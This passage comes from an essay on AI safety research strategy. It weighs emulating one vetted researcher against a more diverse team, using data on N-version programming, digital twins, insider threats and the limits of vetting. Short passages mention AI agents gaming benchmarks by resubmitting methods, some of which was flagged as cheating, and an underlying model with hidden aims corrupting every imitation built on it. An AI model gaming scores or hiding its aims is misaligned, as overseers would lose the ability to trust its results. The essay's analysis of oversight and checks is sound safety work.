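One reply to the monoculture objection came from the supporter of imitation who had listed exceptions to the argument that the copies would fail only where the researchers would have failed anyway. This person proposed that HCH could contain many people instead of one, and suggested including the entire AI safety community. An AI could learn to imitate the whole group at once, including how its members talk to each other. Or it could imitate each person separately and the imitations could communicate through a fixed channel, such as posts on a forum.

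The supporter would not include the whole world in the emulation, because "malign AI" would then probably leak into the system. The worry is presumably that an imitation predicts what people would do next, so an accurate imitation of everyone on Earth would also predict whatever they build, possibly even the dangerous AI that the project is trying to prevent. The project would then be taking advice from a prediction of that AI. The supporter later decided that leakage was a bigger problem than it first seemed.

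A forum leaves a record that outsiders can read, and the imitations need only exchange text. But researchers would lose whatever they can't put into writing, as they would in HCH. The proposal also helps only to the extent that different people fail on different problems, and software engineers have tested whether they do.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several teams separately write a program to do the same job. The system runs all the versions and uses the majority's output. If three versions each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, at least two will fail on only about three inputs in a million.

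Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave one specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, and told them not to discuss it. Each student wrote a program that reads radar data, checks 15 conditions, most of them geometric, and decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Every program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program because a single set might have filtered out shared mistakes.

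Knight and Leveson then ran all the students' programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight of them failed together. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) estimates that independent programs would have had 127 shared failures.

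The shared mistakes that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both universities, so going to the same university didn't explain them. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer works with limited precision. More than one student forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, with an angle of either zero or 180 degrees. The student with the most experience of this kind of programming made several of the same mistakes as others.

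About half of the faults involved more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and tests may catch one-off slips more easily than common misunderstandings. If research is similar, a careful group's remaining errors may be more alike than the errors it started with, because ordinary review has removed the slips.

The experiment used one small problem, and most of the students had little professional experience. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accusing them of describing it inaccurately. Forty years later, however, AI programmers produced the same pattern. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language. The 48 programs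 that passed the 200 tests had 429 shared failures, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

Most of the faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake. They had to find the smallest circle containing three points, but many found the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. Using a different programming language didn't prevent this, because the mistake came from misunderstanding the geometry. Among pairs of faulty programs in different languages, 81 of 146 failed on exactly the same inputs. Similarly, researchers who share a theory might make the same errors even if they have different job titles or nationalities.

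### Why separate people fail together

People can make the same mistakes without copying each other or having the same teachers. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that it is enough for some inputs to be harder than others. Let θ be the share of all programmers who would get a particular input wrong. Two programmers chosen at random both get it wrong with probability θ². Averaging over all inputs gives:

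chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If failures were independent, the chance would equal the first term. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so Eckhardt and Lee considered independence unlikely in most applications.

The same reasoning applies to researchers. Suppose 60 percent of a field would get the hardest tenth of problems wrong, and 5 percent would get any other problem wrong. One researcher picked at random is then wrong 10.5 percent of the time. Two are both wrong on 3.8 percent of problems, compared with about 1.1 percent if their errors were independent. A majority vote of five is wrong 6.9 percent of the time, a vote of eleven 7.5 percent, and a vote of the whole field 10 percent. Adding different people can therefore make a vote worse, for the same reason that adding copies of Rosa did. Eckhardt and Lee show that this can't happen if,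 on every problem, at most half of the population would be wrong.

Their model assumes that everyone comes from one population and finds the same things hard. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends it to teams that use different methods, and shows that this makes them less likely to fail together. For example, suppose half of a project's problems are mathematical and half concern engineering. Mathematicians get 5 percent of the mathematical problems wrong and 30 percent of the engineering ones, and engineers do the reverse. Two mathematicians are both wrong on 4.6 percent of problems, but a mathematician and an engineer are both wrong on only 1.5 percent. That is lower than the 3.1 percent expected if errors were independent, because the problems one finds hard are easier for the other.

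The AI safety community would probably be more like two mathematicians, since its members read the same papers and blog posts and have learned many of the same arguments about why AI is dangerous. One alignment researcher who looked through about twenty recent posts on a leading forum for the field judged that all the research posts came from a single viewpoint. That was only one person's impression, but the proposal would use a forum like this to connect the imitations.

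Hiring can narrow the group further. A few laboratories and funders decide who works in the field, and they tend to pick people whose reasoning they find convincing. The project's examiners would then select from that group, probably using the same tests for everyone. If the examiners also thought planted flaws were a fair test of a model that reviews code, they might not notice that every candidate had made Rosa's mistake. Someone from outside the field might notice, but would need time to learn the subject and would make other mistakes while learning it.

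### Several versions can still beat one

Extra versions can still help when they share some failures. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a single program failed on about 702 of the million inputs on average. Their counts imply that a majority vote among three programs, averaged over every possible group of three, would have failed on at most 37. If the programs had failed independently, that number would have been about one. The assumption of independence was badly wrong, but voting would still have removed about 95 percent of failures.

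Ron and colleagues found a smaller gain. The average number of failures fell from 387 for one program to 131 for three programs that voted. Much of this drop came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times each, apparently because at least two of the three programs had drawn the wrong circle.

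Engineers have long argued about whether writing several versions of a program is worth the cost. *N-version design versus one good version* (Hatton, 1997) concluded that several versions are more reliable than one good one and pay for themselves in the long run, especially where failures are expensive. *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) describes Lui Sha's opposing argument that a team with a fixed budget should almost always spend it all on one version, even if errors were independent. Sha's argument has some force for emulations because each additional person would need to be scanned and vetted, but running the emulations afterwards would presumably cost about the same whoever they were.

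Littlewood, Popov and Strigini offer a more modest defence of diversity in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001). Software projects vary greatly in quality, so a second version protects against the first being unusually bad. A project that relies only on Rosa takes the same kind of risk, since she may be much worse on the questions that matter than her record suggests.

Littlewood and colleagues also report a result in favour of identical copies. Tandem computers ran two copies of the same software on loosely connected machines, and the second copy kept the system going through 82 percent of failures caused by software. Many of those failures required a combination of circumstances that didn't occur on both machines at once. Copies of Rosa in slightly different circumstances could similarly correct each other's errors when those errors depend on circumstances, but they couldn't correct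 a mistaken belief that she holds in all circumstances.

These numbers probably overstate how much using different people would help in research. The programs were nearly always right, so shared failures were rare even at ten times the expected number. When one of Knight and Leveson's programs failed, another chosen at random failed on the same input less than 2 percent of the time. Judging which research will succeed is more like economic forecasting, where experts' errors are far more alike.

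### When one model imitates everyone

Imitations of different people can share errors that the people themselves don't, because one AI model may produce all the imitations. Anything the model gets wrong about people in general then becomes a bias shared by the whole team. The imitations may also resemble each other more than the people do.

Researchers have studied this using "digital twins", which are language models given information about a real person and told to answer as that person would. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built twins from two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. The twins matched their originals' answers to 69 percent of questions from a large social survey. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated 81 percent of their own answers, so by this measure the twins were 85 percent as accurate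 as the people themselves. Twins given only a person's age, gender, race and politics still reached 71 percent on this measure.

A tougher test gave much worse results. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then gave the people and their twins 19 new studies. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers to a given question averaged only 0.20.

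The two results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the researchers measured different things. A twin can match most of a person's answers just by giving the answers nearly everyone gives. The correlation of 0.20 measures how well the twins predict which people will give higher or lower answers than others. A project that imitates several people to get different views needs twins that can predict those differences.

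Peng and colleagues also found that the twins were too alike. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of 164 measures. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answer was typically 0.25 away from its own person's answer, but only 0.18 away from the answer the model gave with no personal information. The twins also shared opinions that their originals didn't hold. For example, they were more accepting of hiring by algorithm and thought online targeting less intrusive. The twins' average answer missed the real average by about as much as the average of ten randomly chosen people would.

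Newer models do better. Park and colleagues later revised their study using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, giving it survey answers as well as interviews. The twins' answers now matched their own person's more often (73 percent of the time) than they matched those of a twin with no personal information (64 percent). They also varied 87 percent as much as people's answers. But their answers followed political ideology more closely than people's did. In games played for money, the twins still leaned too far towards the choices that would earn the most, and giving them more information about each person did not correct this.

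Surveys measure only part of what matters for research. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) calls matching survey answers a deliberately narrow test, and *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) notes that no set of inputs fully captures a person. A twin might predict how Rosa votes but not which proof she would find suspicious. Still, some of the twins' faults as imitations might help a research project. For example, they tended to know facts that their originals didn't, which could make them better researchers.

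In the airport example, the average guess of a large group of different people is only five minutes short. If a model imitates these people but makes each guess ten minutes lower than the real person's, the average is 15 minutes short, as bad as copies of Rosa. If the model instead made each guess ten minutes higher, the average would be five minutes too high, but nobody could count on the error going that way.

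A project could look for this problem by giving the original people new questions and checking whether each imitation predicts its own person better than it predicts the others. It could also build the imitations on models from different companies, although those models share many errors too. Emulations would not share a language model, but they would use the same scanning process and simulation software. A flaw in that software, such as the memory problem that davidad's plan risks, would affect every emulation.

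### Voting, debating and stopping

A project that emulates several people has to decide how to combine their work. Voting is simple, and in the earlier example the majority of eleven people with independent errors was right about 92 percent of the time. But a vote discards the reasons for each answer, and the one person who understands a hard problem can easily be outvoted.

Debate gives that person a chance to explain. A colleague who doubts Rosa's conclusion should also read her report more critically than another copy of her would. But the most persuasive person may win without being right, and if the others read Rosa's opinion first, they may start from her assumptions.

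Separate teams would avoid that if each committed to an answer before reading the others', and debated afterwards. Such teams can still inherit a mistake from whoever sets the question. Knight and Leveson mention an earlier experiment that used specifications in three different languages, all written by the same person, so the independence was only "syntactic". Another project compared two independently written specifications before anyone began programming, which exposed mistakes in the specifications. If Rosa wrote the question for every team, they would all work on her version of the problem. A project could instead ask two people to write the question separately and discuss the differences before work begins.

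Keeping teams apart also makes some mistakes harder to catch. Airbus used different versions of software on several of its aircraft, but Boeing decided against this for its 777. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing would have had to restrict communication between its software and systems engineers, which was an important way of catching mistakes in the requirements. Likewise, researchers kept apart for a year might spend it on a question that a short conversation would have shown to be confused.

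The project could also treat disagreement as a reason to stop. In the Gothenburg area, Swedish State Railways ran two programs to control signals, and the lights turned red if the programs gave different results. The table uses Knight and Leveson's counts to show how much this can help. It averages over all possible pairs and groups of three, and assumes the worst case, that programs that fail together always give the same wrong answer.

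| Arrangement | Wrong results accepted per million inputs | Stops per million inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 702 | 0 |
| Three programs, majority vote | 37 | 0 |
| Two programs, stop if they differ | 13 | about 1,380 |
| Three programs, stop unless all agree | 1 | about 2,070 |

Two programs that stop when they disagree let through fewer mistakes than three that vote, but stopping isn't always possible. Eckhardt and Lee assumed that critical functions such as flight control couldn't stop, so they counted any majority failure as a system failure, even a visible one. A research project can usually wait, particularly when the decision is whether to release a model.

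But researchers would disagree far more often than these programs did. A project that stopped whenever its researchers disagreed as much as the teams that analysed the football data would get little done, so it would need to decide in advance which disagreements matter. The Airbus A310's flap controls followed roughly this approach. Two programs ran side by side, and the system disconnected only if their outputs differed by more than a set amount after a set delay.

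The project might halt a release whenever one person predicts serious harm and the others can't find a mistake in the argument. It could use a looser rule for choosing the next experiment. Neither rule would catch a mistake that everyone makes, because no one would disagree.

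## How should depth of vetting be weighed against diversity of views?

A team of different people avoids many of the mistakes that copies of Rosa would share. But any new member might be dishonest, and a project with a fixed budget can't vet three people as thoroughly as one. If one person could do serious harm alone, each added person increases the risk. If serious harm takes two people acting together, three lightly vetted people can be safer than one thoroughly vetted person, as long as the same cause is unlikely to corrupt more than one of them.

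### One examination or three

Suppose that fully vetting Rosa leaves a 1 percent chance that she is untrustworthy, and that splitting the same budget equally among three people leaves a 3 percent chance for each of them.

The chance that all three are trustworthy is 0.97³, or 91.3 percent, which leaves an 8.7 percent chance that at least one is not. If any one of them could copy a dangerous AI model to an outside computer, the project would run nearly nine times the risk it ran with Rosa alone. If the system instead released a model only when two different people approved, the risk would be the chance that at least two of the three are untrustworthy. Assuming their failures are independent, that chance is 3 × 0.03² × 0.97 + 0.03³, or about 0.26 percent, roughly a quarter of the risk with Rosa alone.

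Requiring two copies of Rosa to approve would not have this effect. If Rosa is untrustworthy, so are her copies, so the risk stays at 1 percent however many of them have to sign. The rule must therefore count all copies of one person as one signature.

Neither result depends much on how good the lighter examination is. When one person can do harm alone, three people are riskier than Rosa even if examining each with a third of the effort works as well as a full examination, because the chance that at least one is untrustworthy is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 percent. When two must act together to do harm and their failures are independent, each person could have almost a 6 percent chance of being untrustworthy before the team became as risky as Rosa.

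The same problem arises in guarding nuclear plants. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, many experts wanted more guards at American plants. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could increase the danger, partly because each extra guard might help the attackers. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed, but pointed out that a larger force can also post two people wherever one insider could cause a catastrophe. People who handle nuclear weapons already work under a two-person rule, and Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule.

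Bunn also warned that pressure to hire guards quickly can lead to weaker background checks and cited some evidence that this had happened at American plants after 2001. A project racing to make AI safe would face similar pressure. American security clearances may have the same problem on a far larger scale. About 5.1 million people held one in 2014, and a piece in Stanford News (2017) argues that checks often become less reliable as more people need them.

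A dishonest researcher could also do harm in ways that approval rules don't cover, such as leaving a weakness in a safety test or arguing for a method she knows is flawed. A second person would have to review her work closely to notice. Requiring all three people to approve everything would make a harmful release less likely still, but it would let any one of them block the project, and there is an 8.7 percent chance that at least one is untrustworthy.

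The project also has to weigh dishonesty against honest mistakes. In the earlier voting example, using three different people instead of many copies of Rosa raised the share of right decisions by 8.4 percentage points. If any of the three could do serious harm alone, using them also raises the chance of having a traitor by 7.7 points. For a single decision, using three people is then worthwhile only if an honest mistake is nearly as bad as a betrayal. A project makes many decisions, which favours diversity, but it might never recover from one betrayal. If it takes two people to do serious harm, the team makes more right decisions and is also less likely to suffer serious harm from traitors.

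### When one cause corrupts several people

The figure of 0.26 percent holds only if the three people fail independently. But a single cause might make all three untrustworthy. For example, a hostile government might have learned how to pass the examination and supplied all the candidates. In the table, each person's total risk stays at 3 percent, and any risk that doesn't come from the shared cause is independent.

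| Chance of a shared cause | At least one person is untrustworthy | At least two are |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.7% | 0.26% |
| 0.5% | 7.8% | 0.69% |
| 1% | 6.9% | 1.12% |
| 3% | 3% | 3% |

The team stops being safer than Rosa once the chance of a shared cause passes about 0.9 percent. That is less than a third of each person's risk, so even moderate shared risk cancels the benefit of a two-person rule.

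*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes cases where two people were not much safer than one. In June 1984 the Indian government attacked Sikh separatists who had occupied the Golden Temple in Amritsar. Officials suggested moving Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's Sikh bodyguards to the edge of her compound, but she refused because she thought this would undermine her claim to be secular. That October, two of the bodyguards conspired and killed her. One was her favourite and had guarded her for a long time. The attack on the temple had presumably turned both men against her.

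In 2004, two managers had to work together to open a vault at the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland. Thieves kidnapped both managers' families and got away with £26 million. Prosecutors later charged one manager with taking part, but a court acquitted him. A perfect test of honesty would not have prevented this robbery, because the thieves forced honest people to help them.

Criminals would find it harder to reach emulations on a sealed computer, but whoever controlled the computer could threaten or deceive all of them. Researchers from one community might also share a cause. If several believed that a particular company must never control advanced AI, one piece of news could persuade them to break the rules together.

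### What can vetting detect?

Examiners would find it hard to confirm that an examination leaves only a 1 percent risk of betrayal. To be 95 percent confident that the risk is below 1 percent, they would have to see about 300 people who had passed face real temptation without a single betrayal.

The best evidence on vetting comes from ordinary hiring, where researchers usually measure job performance instead of honesty. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, combined earlier reviews of how well different methods predict it:

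| Method | Correlation with job performance |
|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.40 |
| Sample of the work | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.31 |
| Integrity test | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 |

In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers by fixed rules. If scores and performance follow normal distributions, a correlation of 0.42 between them means that 64 percent of people who score above average go on to perform above average, compared with 50 percent if the interview were useless.

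Many of these figures are lower than older estimates. When employers hire people with better scores, the staff's scores can vary less than the applicants' did, which makes a method look less predictive than it is. Earlier researchers adjusted for this, but often by too much, because they applied large corrections to studies that tested existing employees. Most of those employees had been hired by other methods, so their scores varied nearly as much as applicants' would.

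Integrity tests ask people about themselves to predict theft and other misconduct. The 0.31 in the table is the average of two reviews' results, 0.44 and 0.18, and nobody has explained the difference. The tests' accuracy also seems to vary widely between workplaces. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) estimate in a follow-up paper, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, that the correlation falls below 0.05 in about one setting in ten. Someone hiring people for emulation couldn't know in advance whether their project was one of those settings.

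For misconduct itself, the results depend on who reports it. *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) found a correlation of 0.42 between test scores and misconduct people admitted to, but only 0.15 with misconduct in employers' records and 0.11 with misconduct others reported. People who answer the test frankly may also be frank about what they have done, which would inflate the 0.42. Records leave out misconduct nobody noticed, which would lower the 0.15. The true figure is probably in between.

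Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (2012), in *Integrity Tests Predict Counterproductive Work Behaviors and Job Performance Well*, objected that this review had used only part of the available data. But even the more favourable *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* found that the tests predicted disruptive behaviour in general better than theft alone. The main worry for a project would be one rare, deliberate betrayal, which is even further from everyday misconduct than theft is.

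An employer with thousands of staff can benefit from a weak integrity test. Sackett, in *Integrity Testing for Personnel Selection*, says the case for these tests is that a workforce selected with them misbehaves less overall. A project choosing one or three people is selecting too few for the test's mistakes to average out.

Governments vet people in sensitive jobs more thoroughly and still miss some threats. Bunn and Sagan mention Aldrich Ames, a Soviet spy inside the CIA who passed lie detector tests. In other cases, there may have been nothing to find yet. Leonid Smirnov had worked for years at a Russian nuclear facility before he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992. An emulation saved soon after vetting would have less time to change than Smirnov had, but working as one of many copies would be a much stranger job than his.

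### Does three times the testing help?

Different tests partly measure the same thing, so each extra one adds less. Suppose every test has a correlation of v with later performance and r with every other test. Adding up the scores from k tests gives a combined correlation of:

v × √(k / (1 + (k−1)r))

The fraction under the square root is the effective number of tests, calculated with the same formula as the effective number of judges. If v and r are both 0.3, three tests combined have a correlation of 0.41 with performance, and nine have a correlation of 0.49. Adding more tests could not raise the correlation above 0.55. Three tests would therefore provide more than four fifths of the predictive power of nine.

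Those values are invented but reasonable. Sackett and colleagues list correlations of mostly 0.3 to 0.5 between ability tests and other selection methods. In their follow-up, the average correlation with performance was 0.47 across all combinations of one to five common methods. That isn't much higher than the 0.42 for structured interviews alone, although the average includes weak combinations.

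If tests of honesty work the same way, lighter vetting works better than the first illustration assumed. Suppose a third of the effort leaves each person with a 1.5 percent risk instead of 3 percent. The risk for three people is then 4.4 percent if one can do harm alone, and about 0.07 percent if two must act together and their failures are independent.

But a long examination can do more than repeat similar tests. Examiners could talk to people who worked with Rosa 20 years ago, or watch how she treats colleagues after a failure. These checks might expose someone who could fool any questionnaire, and the hiring studies don't measure how much such checks would help.

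### Honest people with the wrong ideas

Even a perfect test of honesty would not reveal Rosa's blind spots. If she mistakenly believed that planted flaws are a fair test of a model that reviews code, she could defend that belief and still pass a lie detector. Examiners can also test her knowledge, but they can mark her wrong only when they know the right answer.

Examining several people gives the examiners another way to find these problems. If three candidates answer the same research question and one says that planted flaws prove very little, the examiners learn that the issue is open, even if they can't tell who is right. They might never come across the issue if they spent a month questioning only Rosa. Because this benefit comes from the interviews, the project could get it even if it planned to emulate only one candidate.

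However, examiners may prefer candidates who think as they do. The sociologist Lauren Rivera interviewed 120 people who hired for elite American banks, law firms and consultancies, and reported in 2012 that they often favoured candidates whose backgrounds and leisure interests resembled their own. This is only indirect evidence, because people with similar backgrounds and hobbies don't necessarily share opinions about AI. But the AI graders that gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own showed a comparable preference, and in their case the similarity was in the answers themselves.

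Bunn and Sagan warn managers about the "halo effect", the habit of assuming that well-liked employees are trustworthy. An examiner could easily make this mistake about a researcher whose arguments seem sensible. A small preference for like-minded candidates also has a large effect on a small team. Suppose examiners pick three people from a large pool in which half the candidates reason as they do. If the examiners have no preference, there is a 12.5 percent chance that all three will be like-minded. If they are twice as likely to pick a like-minded candidate as any other, the chance is about 30 percent.

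Structured interviews should help, because they leave less room for personal liking. Unstructured interviews predict performance much less accurately, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. The project could also have one group of examiners judge honesty without hearing the candidates' research opinions. A second group, including people from outside the field, would then look among those who passed for competent people who disagree with Rosa on important questions.

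The pool of candidates may be narrow before vetting begins. Current methods of scanning a brain in enough detail destroy it, so every candidate must be willing to die, at least temporarily. Volunteers would probably have unusually strong beliefs about the danger of AI and about whether a copy of a person is that person. Interviews can't find candidates with different views if those people never apply.

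### What each extra person costs

A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, estimates that scanning one human brain would cost roughly a billion dollars if the work took several years. Running the emulation would cost about $40,000 an hour (plausibly $20,000 to $80,000) because it would need around 20,000 of today's AI chips. These figures are rough, since an AI model mostly wrote the appendices behind them. The scanning estimate is far below davidad's estimate of more than $100 billion for microscopes alone, partly because the memo assumes faster microscopes.

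A high fixed cost per person favours copying, though less so in larger projects. Once the project has paid to scan Rosa, another copy of her costs only the hourly rate, while a colleague costs a billion dollars more. Running five emulations continuously for a year would cost about $1.75 billion, so scanning three people instead of one would raise the total from $2.75 billion to $4.75 billion. With 50 emulations, the total would rise from $18.5 billion to $20.5 billion, an increase of only 11 percent. Projects that rely on many emulations have the greatest need for different people, and adding them raises the total cost of those projects by the smallest proportion.

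Scanning Rosa quickly could make it even cheaper to scan more people. The memo estimates that a one-year scan would need about 16,000 microscopes and cost roughly $4 billion. The microscopes should last three to five years, so the project could reuse them to scan her colleagues and pay mainly for staff and materials. Research into how neurons change as a person learns would also be mostly a one-time expense.

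Vetting a running emulation would be cheap compared with scanning. At $40,000 an hour, 300 one-hour tests in which a copy has a chance to misbehave would cost $12 million, about 1 percent of the cost of a scan. A project that could afford three scans would have little reason to save money by examining each person less, so the fixed vetting budget matters most before scanning, when examiners are still vetting living candidates. If a copy passed all 300 tests, the examiners could be fairly confident that she would seldom misbehave in similar situations, but a patient traitor who suspected she was being tested would pass every time.

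A project might also ignore a bad result after spending so much to get it. Bunn and Sagan describe Nidal Hasan, an American army psychiatrist who openly defended suicide bombers for years before he killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009. All his formal evaluations were positive, partly because the army was short of officers with his skills and removing one took a lot of work. Managers who had just paid a billion dollars for an emulation would have even more reason to explain away a warning sign.

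Trained imitations could have very different costs. Park and colleagues built their digital twins from two-hour interviews, and a developer who already has a suitable language model can add another person for very little. The memo estimates that the chips needed for one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. Cost would then be a poor reason to copy only Rosa. But an imitation good enough for research might need years of recordings from each person, which would bring back some of the fixed cost.

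Vetting the people would also cover less of the risk. If the underlying model has hidden aims, every imitation built on it could be untrustworthy, even if the people being imitated are honest. This is a shared cause like those in the earlier table, and a two-person rule would offer little protection against it. The developers would need to examine the model as carefully as the people.

The memo also gives reasons to doubt that emulated people would be more trustworthy than AI systems. Developers can see much more of what happens inside a language model, and by the time emulation works they will have spent far more effort testing language models. Drugs and small genetic differences can noticeably change how a person thinks, so slightly wrong rules for how neurons learn might produce someone "effectively drunk or insane". Even a perfect emulation would live in circumstances no human has experienced.

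The point about small errors seems the strongest. Most of the case for Rosa rests on what examiners learned about her while she was alive, and that counts for less if the emulation differs from her in ways nobody understands. The comparison with AI is harder to judge, because seeing inside a language model helps only if developers can interpret what they see. A project that takes the memo's doubts seriously should keep much of its vetting budget for the running emulations rather than spend it all on choosing whom to scan.

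## Which checks do not share the emulated person's blind spots?

Proof checkers, experiments, scored forecasts, outside reviewers and AI models from other developers can all catch mistakes that every copy of Rosa would miss. A check is independent if its chance of missing an error doesn't depend on the blind spots of whoever produced the result. None of these five is fully independent, because someone still has to choose what to test and interpret the result. If Rosa does this, her blind spots can affect the check too.

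### Computer proof checking

A person or an AI can write a proof in a formal language, and a proof checker such as Lean then checks whether each step follows from the definitions and axioms. The author's reputation and prose style don't affect the result. If a thousand copies of Rosa overlook the same gap in a proof, Lean will still reject the proof.

But Lean can't confirm that the theorem is the one people needed. Suppose a company wants faster software for multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), so it asks for a proof that a new method multiplies two n-by-n matrices in a number of steps proportional to n^2.5, compared with n³ for the textbook method. "Proportional to" allows any constant multiplier, and if the new method takes a million times n^2.5 steps, it is slower than the textbook method for every matrix with fewer than a trillion rows. Lean would accept a correct proof even though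 the method wouldn't make the company's software any faster.

Rosa could make a similar mistake about safety. Suppose her copies prove that no code reaches customers until an AI model has reviewed it, where "reviewed" means that the model has returned a verdict. If the model runs out of time on a file, it returns "no flaws found", so the file reaches customers unread even though the theorem is true. Every copy would probably find the definition natural, so somebody who isn't a copy should read it. That needn't take long, because a theorem's definitions and statement are usually much shorter than its proof.

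### Experiments

An experiment's results can contradict its designers, even if they all think alike. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, applied this kind of check to something close to copies. Teams of five AI agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, tried to train ten bad habits out of small models, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). An agent would propose a method, train a model for about 30 minutes and receive a score from three to five benchmarks (standard tests). The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers didn't tell them about one further benchmark.

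The agents chose very similar methods. For sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach they had found in the literature. For power seeking, 95 percent used preference optimisation. Scores still rose, and for all ten habits the method with the highest score also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. But the agents may have missed better methods by choosing such similar ones. When the researchers accepted only methods that another model judged novel, scores were at least as good as before. On a separate audit, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

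Copies can therefore make progress even if they favour the same methods, as long as a score shows when a method fails. Rosa's blind spots would do more damage in the choice of tests. Chen and colleagues found that improvements from working on a single benchmark didn't generalise, so they combined benchmarks from different sources. People had also picked the ten bad habits in advance. If nobody has thought of a failure, it has no benchmark, so the agents have no score to improve.

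A project with thousands of copies should save some tests to use only once, at the end, because repeated attempts at the same test eventually produce a lucky pass. The researchers flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 proposed methods for cheating, and most of those were old methods that the agents had resubmitted in the hope of a better score.

Somebody also has to interpret an experiment's result. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for signs that the Earth was moving through the ether, the medium that physicists believed carried light, and found none. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether theory by proposing that moving objects shrink along their direction of travel by just enough to hide the effect. Physicists gave up the ether only after Einstein published his theory of relativity in 1905. Copies of Lorentz could have repeated the experiment many times and explained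 the result the same way each time.

### Scored forecasts

Forecasts make it harder to explain a result away. Before an experiment, Rosa writes down how likely she thinks each outcome is, and someone scores her forecasts afterwards. A common measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90 percent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't.

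Suppose Rosa gives a 90 percent probability to each of 50 unrelated predictions, and only 35 come true. If her probabilities were accurate, about 45 should have come true, and the chance of 35 or fewer would be less than one in 10,000. The project can then place less confidence in her next 90 percent prediction, even without knowing why she is overconfident. It would learn much less from fifty copies forecasting a single event, since they would mostly be right or wrong together.

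The project can score the forecast "the model will catch at least 90 of these 100 flaws" within a day. Scoring "this method will still work on much more capable models" would take years, and by then the project would already have made the decision that depended on it. Skill at short-range forecasts is only weak evidence of skill at long-range ones. Somebody other than Rosa should also write the forecasting questions, or they will cover only the uncertainties she has thought of.

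### Outsiders, opponents and other AI models

Outside reviewers can notice that everyone has been testing the wrong thing. In January 1992 an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg flew into a mountain, killing 87 people. Investigators thought the pilots had probably meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a different mode and treated the setting as 3,300 feet a minute. The autopilot did what its designers had specified, so it would have passed a test against its specification. Researchers who study how people use machines helped make "mode confusion" a recognised danger in aviation.

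A reviewer from Rosa's own field would share more of her assumptions than these researchers shared with autopilot designers. A reviewer from a distant field may spend weeks learning the subject and raise objections that specialists answered long ago. The project could use both kinds of reviewer, as long as Rosa doesn't choose them.

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study or analysis together, often with a neutral colleague. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness stopped rising once household income reached about $75,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth reported in 2021 that it kept rising well beyond that. In 2023 Killingsworth and Kahneman published a joint reanalysis of Killingsworth's data, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as the neutral colleague. They found that happiness kept rising with income for most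 people but levelled off at about $100,000 for the unhappiest fifth or so.

Both men had missed something. The questions in the 2010 survey couldn't separate happy people from very happy ones, so the survey had mostly measured unhappiness. Killingsworth had looked at averages, which hid the unhappy minority. Copies of either man would have had much less reason to look for the other's pattern. A copy of Rosa playing devil's advocate has no rival result to defend, so the project would need an opponent who does. It would also need a question that both sides agree the data can answer.

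An AI model from another developer is cheaper and faster than any of these people. It was trained on far more sources than Rosa has read, but its training data probably includes the papers that shaped her views. The earlier tests also showed that models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. Still, if developers built an imitation of Rosa from a language model, they should use a different company's model to check its work. Chen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to look for cheating by agents running on the same model, so they may have missed anything that it doesn't classify as cheating.

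### How much does a second check add?

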